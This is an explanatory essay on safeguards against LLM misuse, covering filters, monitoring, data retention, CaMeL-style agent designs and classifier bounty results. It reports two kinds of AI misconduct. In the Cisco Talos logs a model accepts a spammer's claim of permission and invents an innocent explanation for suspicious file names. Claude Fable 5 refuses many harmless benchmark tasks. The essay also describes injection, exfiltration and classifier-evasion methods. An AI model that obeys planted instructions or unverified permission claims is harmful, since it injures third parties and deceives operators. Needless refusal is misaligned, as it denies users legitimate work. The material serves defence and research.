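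OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is hard on anyone it blocks by mistake. The operator could in principle give that person a new identifier, but a user blocked for actual misuse could get one just as easily by opening another account, which OpenAI asks operators to prevent.

A separate set of checks covers hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026 the company applies them to models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, that it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and further requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy".

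If an organisation sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, because all of the organisation's requests arrive under one account and OpenAI can't tell one attacker from thousands of innocent users. A company that sells a code-checking tool to 500 clients could lose its service because one of them tried to write malware. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, so a developer in a hurry could easily leave them out.

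These checks will sometimes flag the wrong people, because testing a company's defences involves many of the same steps as attacking it. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating the system and may flag legitimate research or defensive work. It offers vetted users a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Users who think they were restricted by mistake and can't wait for the seven-day period to end can contact support.

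### How filters and monitoring improve each other

Moderation supplies much of the evidence that monitoring uses. Azure's abuse monitoring, for example, begins with a harm classifier, so an operator who wants good monitoring has a reason to want good moderation. Moderation errors also carry over into monitoring. If the classifier misses threats in Polish, a user who makes such threats will have a clean history.

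Information can also flow the other way. Qiyang describes a dashboard that reports how many requests Microsoft's filter blocked, in which categories and at what severity. If the retailer's filter blocks many more prompts as sexual content the week a new range of underwear goes on sale, the retailer can guess that its threshold is too strict and loosen it. The dashboard helps operators adjust the settings, but it doesn't improve the classifier itself.

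In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could keep itself up to date by learning from the traffic it monitors. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the first month of data, using human-checked labels. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months because users had moved on to newer jailbreaks.

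Their remedy was *self-training*. At the end of each week, the detector labels all the prompts that arrived during that week. Piet and colleagues add these to the training data as though the labels were correct, train a new detector on everything collected so far, and use it for the following week. The results over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, were:

| Detector | Miss rate |
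|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 4.2 percent |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3 percent |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3 percent |

Among 1,000 jailbreaks, self-training would cut the number missed from about 42 to 3. It did as well as human labelling and needed no human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues think it worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new jailbreaks were similar enough to the old ones for the previous week's detector to detect them, and the next detector could learn from their differences.

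How well the method worked depended on how carefully it was applied. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.3 percent, it missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for a detector retrained on human labels. It did worse still when retrained less often. One attempt to save money was to retrain only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. With half the data, the miss rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate was 2.2 percent, slightly worse than with no retraining.

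Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail against a jailbreak unlike any before it, so they built a second system called *active monitoring*. When OpenAI's moderation service flags an answer as harmful, a language model separates the prompt into the harmful question and the wording around it. The system then puts ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, into the same wording and sends them to a test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the wording is probably a jailbreak that works for almost any question.

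On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The self-trained detector did better on that dataset, but active monitoring was far better at catching two automated attacks that were not in it, GCG and AutoDAN. Counting only prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79 percent of the GCG attacks and the self-trained detector caught 14 percent. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

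Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use active monitoring to find new kinds of jailbreak and then add examples to the detector's training data. They didn't test that whole process, but they found that active monitoring could catch about three-quarters of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and that the detector had missed. Moderation triggers active monitoring, so active monitoring will also miss any attack whose answer looks harmless, such as the cheerful email summary that hid a refund.

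The 4 percent and 0.3 percent figures probably make both detectors look better than they are. The harmless prompts came from real users, but most of the jailbreaks did not. Piet and colleagues generated about 3,000 of the 3,900 by sampling from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, favoring popular and fast-rising ones, and attaching harmful questions. The same jailbreaks therefore recur many times, which helps a detector that has learned them. The data are also almost three years old and cover only single messages and general-purpose jailbreaks written by people.

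The attackers also didn't know about the detector. Someone who did could look for a jailbreak that it labels harmless and then send it many times before the weekly retraining. The next detector would learn from those wrong labels. Piet and colleagues found no such effect, but their data included no one trying to cause it.

### Privacy and what monitoring loses without stored data

The self-training method that Piet and colleagues tested needs every prompt from a period of up to ten months. Few companies would want a supplier to keep their employees' prompts that long, and many object to much shorter periods. The prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or unpublished financial results, and storing them creates a risk of theft. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that completes a booking successfully while its logging system records the customer's card number and security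 code in plain text. They recommend masking sensitive details before storing a log and monitoring who opens it.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. Both keep customer content out of the logs, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

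Microsoft makes a similar exception for approved customers with sensitive data. It doesn't store their prompts for abuse monitoring or let its employees read them. Automated review may continue, but only as each text passes through. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. This may most affect honest customers with unusual work, since human reviewers normally handle complex cases that the automated system can't resolve. If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review to avoid further limits.

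The greater loss is the ability to compare requests over time. Without a copy of last week's refused prompt, nobody can recognise today's request as a near-duplicate. Investigators can't go back through an attack after discovering it, and developers have less material for training the next detector. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange and discarding it at once isn't enough. Retention can also protect the customer. Some of the misuse Anthropic reports involved stolen company passwords, and such misuse is hard to detect without a record of how the account is normally used.

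This is probably why OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers with zero data retention. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may reject it immediately with the "cyber_policy" error, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. For other customers, it can let a doubtful request through and review it later with the rest of the user's history. Without stored text, it has to decide right away, so customers with zero data retention may have their legitimate work interrupted more often. OpenAI still applies its thresholds for repeated suspicious activity to these customers, so it must keep some kind of count even though it doesn't keep the content.

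In 2026 the dispute became commercial. Anthropic began requiring data retention of at least 30 days with its Fable 5 model, and its terms from June ruled out zero data retention wherever customers could use its most capable models. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The customer provides the storage, and the system is meant to find patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its requirement after business customers objected.

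Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and to give eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. By Anthropic's argument, misuse spread over several sessions will be harder to detect in those customers' accounts until the new system is ready.

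Both companies' designs weaken the claim that customers must choose between privacy and monitoring over time. The designs address concerns about who holds the data better than concerns about who acts on it. A bank that learns of a stolen password has a strong incentive to respond quickly, and its staff may be the only people with the legal right to read the prompts. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, a flag sent to its own staff may achieve nothing. OpenAI could help in such a case because it reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention on particular models from a particular customer, keep the content that its classifiers flag and have OpenAI staff read it.

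## The case for repairing the weakness itself

Security engineers plan for the attacks that get through. Suppose the retailer's attack detector catches 99 of every 100 emails that contain a hidden refund order. An attacker who sends 300 of them can expect about three refunds. If the assistant can refund any amount to any card, those three could cost the retailer a great deal. If the payment system refunds only orders that the warehouse has logged as returned, and only to the card used to buy them, the attacker gains nothing.

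Total damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss from each success. Filters and monitoring reduce the first two. Permissions and design reduce the loss, even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. David C recommends that designers rely more on deterministic safeguards (ordinary code with no language model in it) than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He is wary of blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. He also warns buyers about any product that is supposed to "stop" prompt injection.

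### Five weaknesses and their repairs

| Underlying weakness | Example in the retailer's assistant | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies with harmful requests once the filter is off | It forges a receipt if the user wraps the request in a story | Safety training |
| The application obeys untrusted text | It carries out an order hidden in an email | Separating instructions from data |
| Tools have more authority than the task needs | An assistant that only has to summarise emails can also pay refunds | Least privilege, human approval |
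| The application passes the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or shell | A reply contains a command that another program runs | Encoding and validation |
| Authentication is weak, or keys are exposed | A customer cancels a stranger's order by typing its number | Credential control |

Training a model to resist attacks changes the model itself, so the protection remains when the filter is down. Models can differ greatly in their resistance. The AutoDAN jailbreak, for example, nearly always worked on Mistral-7B but seldom on Llama 3.1. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that training gives no guarantee. Computer vision researchers have tried for over a decade to train models that small, deliberate changes to an image can't fool, and they still haven't solved the problem. A retailer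 that rents its model can't retrain it, so it can only choose a more resistant one.

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises the inbox needs only permission to read emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise never giving an agent more access than the person using it has, and preferably giving it less. If a junior employee can't refund more than $100, the assistant shouldn't be able to do so on that employee's behalf.

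Unchecked output is dangerous because other programs may act on it. For example, a chat window that displays images will fetch an image from whatever URL the model writes. If an attacker gets the model to include a customer's address in a URL that points to the attacker's server, the browser sends the address there as soon as the reply appears. A moderation filter would probably miss this because the reply contains only an image link and a polite sentence. The application can prevent the leak by refusing to load images from external URLs. It can also encode the rest of the reply so that the browser displays any code as plain text instead of running it.

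An application should validate the database queries and shell commands a model writes before running them (a shell is a program that runs typed commands). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest writing the database query in advance and letting the model fill in only the blanks. They also warn that apparently harmless commands can have dangerous options. For example, a standard command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, so they would give the agent a simpler search tool that can't. Running the agent's code in a *sandbox*, an environment with few connections to anything else, limits the damage from whatever validation misses.

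Authentication matters because a customer can ask for things that belong to someone else. The retailer can require a login before any return or cancellation, or lock each chat session to one customer's data. Then persuading the model isn't enough to get access to another customer's order.

The retailer's software also has its own keys, such as the one the assistant uses to call the payment system. A thief with that key can call the payment system directly, bypassing the model and every filter around it. Red Hat recommends credentials with a narrow scope because broad, permanent ones make the other safeguards brittle.

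### Why language models don't keep instructions apart from data

Web developers had a similar problem with databases and found a proper solution. Many websites used to build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it. In an *SQL injection*, the visitor types part of a command where the site expects something like a surname, and the database runs it. The solution is the *parameterised query*, in which the site sends the command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the gap as a value, so it doesn't run a command typed into the surname field.

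David C wrote his post because he had noticed many security professionals assuming that prompt injection works like SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates that separation within the model. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

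David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that they can't repair a language model in this respect and can only make the trick less likely and less harmful. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

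One rule he recommends, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order the retailer to pay a refund, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to pay one. The employee would have to start the refund separately.

David C also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few were protected against attack. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

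### Designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. This principle is close to Willison and Bista's.

The strictest design is the *action selector*. The model reads the customer's message and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. It never sees the results. An attacker who gains complete control of the model can only make it pick a different action from the list.

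The *map-reduce* design would suit the retailer's inbox. A separate copy of the model reads each email and can only give a restricted answer, such as a yes or no on whether the email is urgent. The stranger can get their own email marked as urgent, but can't affect how the assistant treats the other thirteen.

*Context minimisation* protects against manipulation by the user. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

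*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, allows the agent more freedom. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is software that runs a program step by step. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the *privileged* model writes a short program, something like this:

```
emails  = read_inbox(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
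show(summary)
```

The privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but never the emails. The quarantined model processes the emails and has no tools. The interpreter runs the program as written. Because the program contains no refund command, nothing a stranger writes in an email can cause a refund.

The email can still corrupt the summary, because the quarantined model is as easy to mislead as any other. In the attack from Dziemian and colleagues' competition that hid a message about a deadline, CaMeL should stop the assistant from marking the message as read, but the quarantined model could still leave the deadline out of the summary.

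Some tasks do need a refund command. If the employee asks the assistant to refund everyone who reports a broken parcel, the attacker can get a refund just by reporting one. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and which other values it depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call. The retailer could forbid any refund whose amount or card number came from an email. But it would have to write such policies itself, and they could miss kinds of cheating it didn't anticipate.

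### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings, including banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Ilia Shumailov worked on both the paper and CaMeL.

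They then built a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent gives work to two to four specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, first without CaMeL and then with every agent using it. They set no policies, so the results show only the effect of fixing the program in advance. The figures are in percent:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
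|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

On average, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. But GPT-4.1 completed only about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. The drop was smaller for the stronger models. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

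Most of the failures had the same cause. The privileged model has to write the whole program before anyone has seen the data, and sometimes a necessary step becomes clear only from the data. If an employee tells the assistant to sort out whatever Anna needs, an ordinary agent reads Anna's email and does what it asks. With CaMeL, the assistant can take only the steps the privileged model foresaw. This loss is hard to avoid because the attacker also wants the assistant to act on requests in an email.

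No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the retailer would have given up 13 percentage points of completed tasks for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark may lack attacks strong enough to succeed, and they point to Dziemian and colleagues' competition, in which every model failed at least some of the time. That seems right, so the decision to use CaMeL depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. A company whose agent transfers large sums might accept the loss of function, while one whose agent drafts replies for staff to edit probably wouldn't.

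*AgentSys* (2026), another proposal for a safer agent design, claims that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. The table only partly supports this. Attacks succeeded less often against Flash Lite than against GPT-4.1, perhaps because Flash Lite was too weak to carry out the attacker's task. But the two strongest models also resisted attacks well.

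All the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

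A retailer that adds a second agent to a secure one can't assume that the combination is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, *multi-CaMeL*, resembles a parameterised query in that one agent sends another instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but completion rates fell further, to 66.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 24.7 percent for GPT-4.1.

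Other tests of such designs disagree. Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, according to a summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, found no clear reduction in successful attacks from either Progent or a CaMeL-style control across five models. Progent also lowered usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. Of the defences added in that round of tests, only a model trained to resist injection measurably helped.

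*INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, and it used only 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and defence. Its results are therefore weak evidence against the original designs. They still give buyers good reason to be careful, because a product with "CaMeL-style" protection may not have CaMeL's guarantee.

### When the attacker simply claims permission

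Many attackers succeed at prompt injection without the ingenuity it sometimes involves. Cisco's threat researchers studied prompt logs from the computers of people who had used coding assistants and chatbots for attacks. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs. Most of the time, the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied.

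Many users claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others said they were in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. One man wanted to send bulk email to millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. He replied that the addresses came from his own old service. The model accepted this, said the ethical problem was solved, and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere.

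In some logs, the models asked for a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement before testing a company's systems. But a user who was refused in one conversation could get help with a similar attack in another by saying that the site was his own.

A better classifier would only partly solve this problem. An honest security tester and a criminal can type the same sentence, and the difference between them may be recorded only in a contract or server ownership records. A safeguard with access only to the conversation has to allow both or refuse both, unless something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

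One repair is to check authorisation outside the model. If someone tells a retailer's assistant that he is the store manager and approves a $4,000 refund, the refund service should look up the role of the account he logged in with. Red Hat likewise says that tools should verify authorisation independently and never treat the model as the authority. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, by Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, compares the problem to phone calls to a company's help desk. Companies solved that problem by introducing callback numbers and making staff check claims against a record, not by hiring more suspicious staff.

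The logs are better evidence that claims of permission can work than of how often they do. Cisco Talos gives no overall success rate, and attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less skilled than others. Attackers who gave up after a first refusal would also have left little evidence.

The remedy also suits the retailer better than it suits the companies whose models appear in the logs. The retailer owns the refund service and can put a check in front of it. Many of the attackers wanted code to run on their own computers against other people's. A model's provider can vet its users, as OpenAI does for some security work, but it can't look up who owns every server on the internet. When a model refused one attacker's request, he switched to an uncensored model.

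### What restrictions cost, and what they can't prevent

Every restriction removes something that honest users might want. A database assistant that never reads the results of its own queries is safe from instructions hidden in the data, but it can't tell whether those results answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs instead. This advice is much harder to follow for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant than for a retailer.

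Requiring human approval can preserve both function and safety only if people read what they approve. An employee who confirms 200 refunds a day will soon stop looking closely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers can become a risk, and that even a careful reviewer may miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters. Approval probably works best when the application rarely requests it, which again requires tight permissions on everything else.

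Some harms don't involve permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's support chatbot and think the largest problem is keeping it on the subject of furniture. A user who gets it to insult the company can post a screenshot, as happened to DPD, without making the chatbot use any tools. The first remedy they consider is a filter that classifies questions and rejects those on other topics, but they note that an attacker could get past it by combining a question about furniture with something else. A fixed list of permitted requests would be stricter, but it would turn away customers whose questions nobody had foreseen.

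Even that list isn't available for a general chatbot. The access controls treat someone with a valid account who asks how to poison a neighbour as an ordinary user. No untrusted document has misled the model, and no tool has exceeded its authority. The harm is in the answer, and the operator can't take away the chatbot's permission to write answers, so only the model's training or a filter on the text can stop it.

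## What can be seen in a single answer, a conversation and an account

If a chatbot explains how to poison a neighbour, anyone who reads the answer will recognise the danger. Supporters of moderation think most harmful answers are this easy to recognise. Supporters of monitoring think the most dangerous users will make sure that no single answer they receive looks harmful. Researchers can test this by giving a classifier more to read (one answer, then the prompt that produced it, then the whole conversation, then everything the same user has asked) and counting how many more attacks it catches with each addition.

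### An answer and its prompt

The answer "Yes, the second one, twice a day" could be advice about shampoo or about a lethal drug, and nobody can tell which without the question. An attacker can create this kind of ambiguity on purpose. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how testers used it to defeat an earlier Anthropic safeguard, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The testers got the model to write answers that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. They also got requests past the prompt classifier by scattering the harmful parts through a long harmless text.

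Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of very hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 49 percent under one of these attacks and 32 percent under another. Someone who uses such an attack to get help with chemistry may therefore get unreliable answers. But the gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

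Their remedy is the *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer against it in small batches as the model writes. To compare it with the old pair of classifiers, they ran a bounty programme for people who could get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

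The old pair had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

That is less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be luck. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old answer classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its greater capability rather than from its access to the whole exchange. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

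The exchange classifier took 50 percent more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10 percent of the traffic to a larger one. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because an alarm only leads to a second check, which the user never notices.

In the final version, an *activation probe* does the first screening. A language model computes thousands of numbers, its activations, for every token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000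 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe was harder to train than to run because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. In use, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system decides those cases on a weighted average of the two scores.

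| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038 percent |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036 percent |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050 percent |

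The three systems that read both sides of the exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the guarded model, the questions and the bounties also changed.

The 0.05 percent, or five requests in 10,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system classified real requests without acting on the results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the rate as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of the first published version. The table suggests a fall of only about a third from the old pair, and a slight rise from the plain exchange classifier. The rate is very low partly because the system looks for one narrow group of subjects that few people ask about. A filter for insults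 or fraud would have far more borderline cases.

Testers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. They had also found none against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme then broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system may well have a similar weakness that the testers lacked the skill or patience to find.

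Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that output moderation can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a rule permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible rewriting would turn a forbidden text into it. If the model can apply any rewriting the user asks for, and the user can undo it, any permitted text might encode a forbidden one. A filter that reads only the answer can never rule this out, so a consistent rule would have to permit everything or forbid everything.

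The proof assumes that the model carries out the rewriting without errors. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models often made errors, though they thought a model that could run code might not. The lower science scores under disguise suggest that errors were still a real obstacle for Claude Opus 4. The proof also assumes that the filter has no information about the rewriting. An exchange classifier often has that information, because the user normally has to explain the rewriting to the model. For filters on prompts, Glukhov and colleagues offer a weaker argument, based on the theorem that no general method can determine what every possible program will do, and they accept that it doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length.

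Supporters of moderation can accept all of this and keep most of their position, because an exchange classifier is still a moderation filter that decides immediately whether to block an answer. The evidence counts against moderating outputs alone, as Xin and colleagues' Crescendo figures did, and supports filters that check both sides of an exchange.

### The rest of the conversation

When an AI system works as an agent, the prompt and the answer are only a small part of the transcript. The retailer's assistant may read fourteen emails and make thirty tool calls before it replies. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 ways of monitoring such transcripts. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts in which a language model played the agent and made up the results of its tools. In some, the user split a harmful task into three to thirteen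 steps. In others, a tool returned a malicious instruction, like the one in the retailer's inbox.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts that four of the monitors then caught when one open-weight model, Gemma 4, did the judging. The figures are in percent:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Injections caught |
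|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78 | 82 |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks | 96 | Could not stay under the 10 percent limit |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's action | 94 | 99.7 |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | The agent's action | 93 | 99.5 |

Reading the conversation lowers the miss rate for split tasks from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. But a monitor that saw only the latest message already caught most of them, which is better than one would expect if the pieces looked harmless. An agent's message often includes the tool call itself, and a command to send stolen passwords somewhere looks bad in any context.

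The injection results show that a monitor's accuracy can depend on the question it is given. The harmless transcripts also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks could not distinguish these transcripts from the harmful ones and did no better than chance. When it was given the same conversation but asked what the agent was doing, it made almost no mistakes. For the retailer, a monitor that looks for suspicious customers could read everything and still miss the fraudulent refund.

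Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the alarm came at a useful time. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late. For split tasks, the first alarm fell between the first harmful commitment and the completed harm in only 14 to 50 percent of harmful transcripts, depending on the monitor. Even these figures overstate performance, because they chose the thresholds using the test results. Choosing the thresholds in advance lowered the figures for Gemma 4 by about 12 points on average.

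Nearly all of the badly timed alarms were early, which an operator might not mind very much. An alarm raised while a user is still preparing a phishing campaign inconveniences a criminal, and in 20 of the 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues inspected, the conversation already contained something harmful.

The monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request. Even monitors told to judge the agent's action flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these conversations on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because nothing harmful happened, but someone monitoring accounts would see a useful record of an attempt. Whether a flag is a mistake can therefore depend on whether the safeguard is meant to block or to keep a history, which makes published false-positive rates hard to compare.

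All of these results depend on allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent, which few operators could accept. At that rate, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would have up to 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers flag 0.05 percent of requests, though for a much narrower kind of harm. The results also come from data in which one model wrote all the agents' messages and another language model placed most of the labels for when the harm began, and the main tests had no attackers who adapted to the monitor.

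### Harm in pieces

A man planning a surprise party for his wife orders a cake from one shop and balloons from another, borrows chairs from a neighbour and asks his wife's colleague when she'll leave work on Friday. Nobody he talks to has reason to suspect a party, but his wife would work it out at once if she saw all four requests.

*Decomposition* is the harmful version of this, in which a user splits a task into requests that each look harmless. Unlike in the disguises above, no answer has a hidden meaning. If the user starts a new conversation for each request, no monitor that reads one conversation at a time can connect the requests.

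Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter on separate answers, whatever its rules, can stop a user from assembling something harmful out of acceptable pieces. A malicious program may consist entirely of functions that ordinary programs also use, and a user can request each one separately. The argument assumes that each piece is acceptable alone, that the user can ask in separate contexts, and that the user knows how the pieces fit together or can learn it from the model. *Position* (2024), a later version of the argument, calls such attacks "compositional threats". Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring.

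The last condition weakens the argument in practice. Someone who already knows how to assemble a weapon from its parts may not need a chatbot to describe the parts. We can't determine from the theory how much such a person gains.

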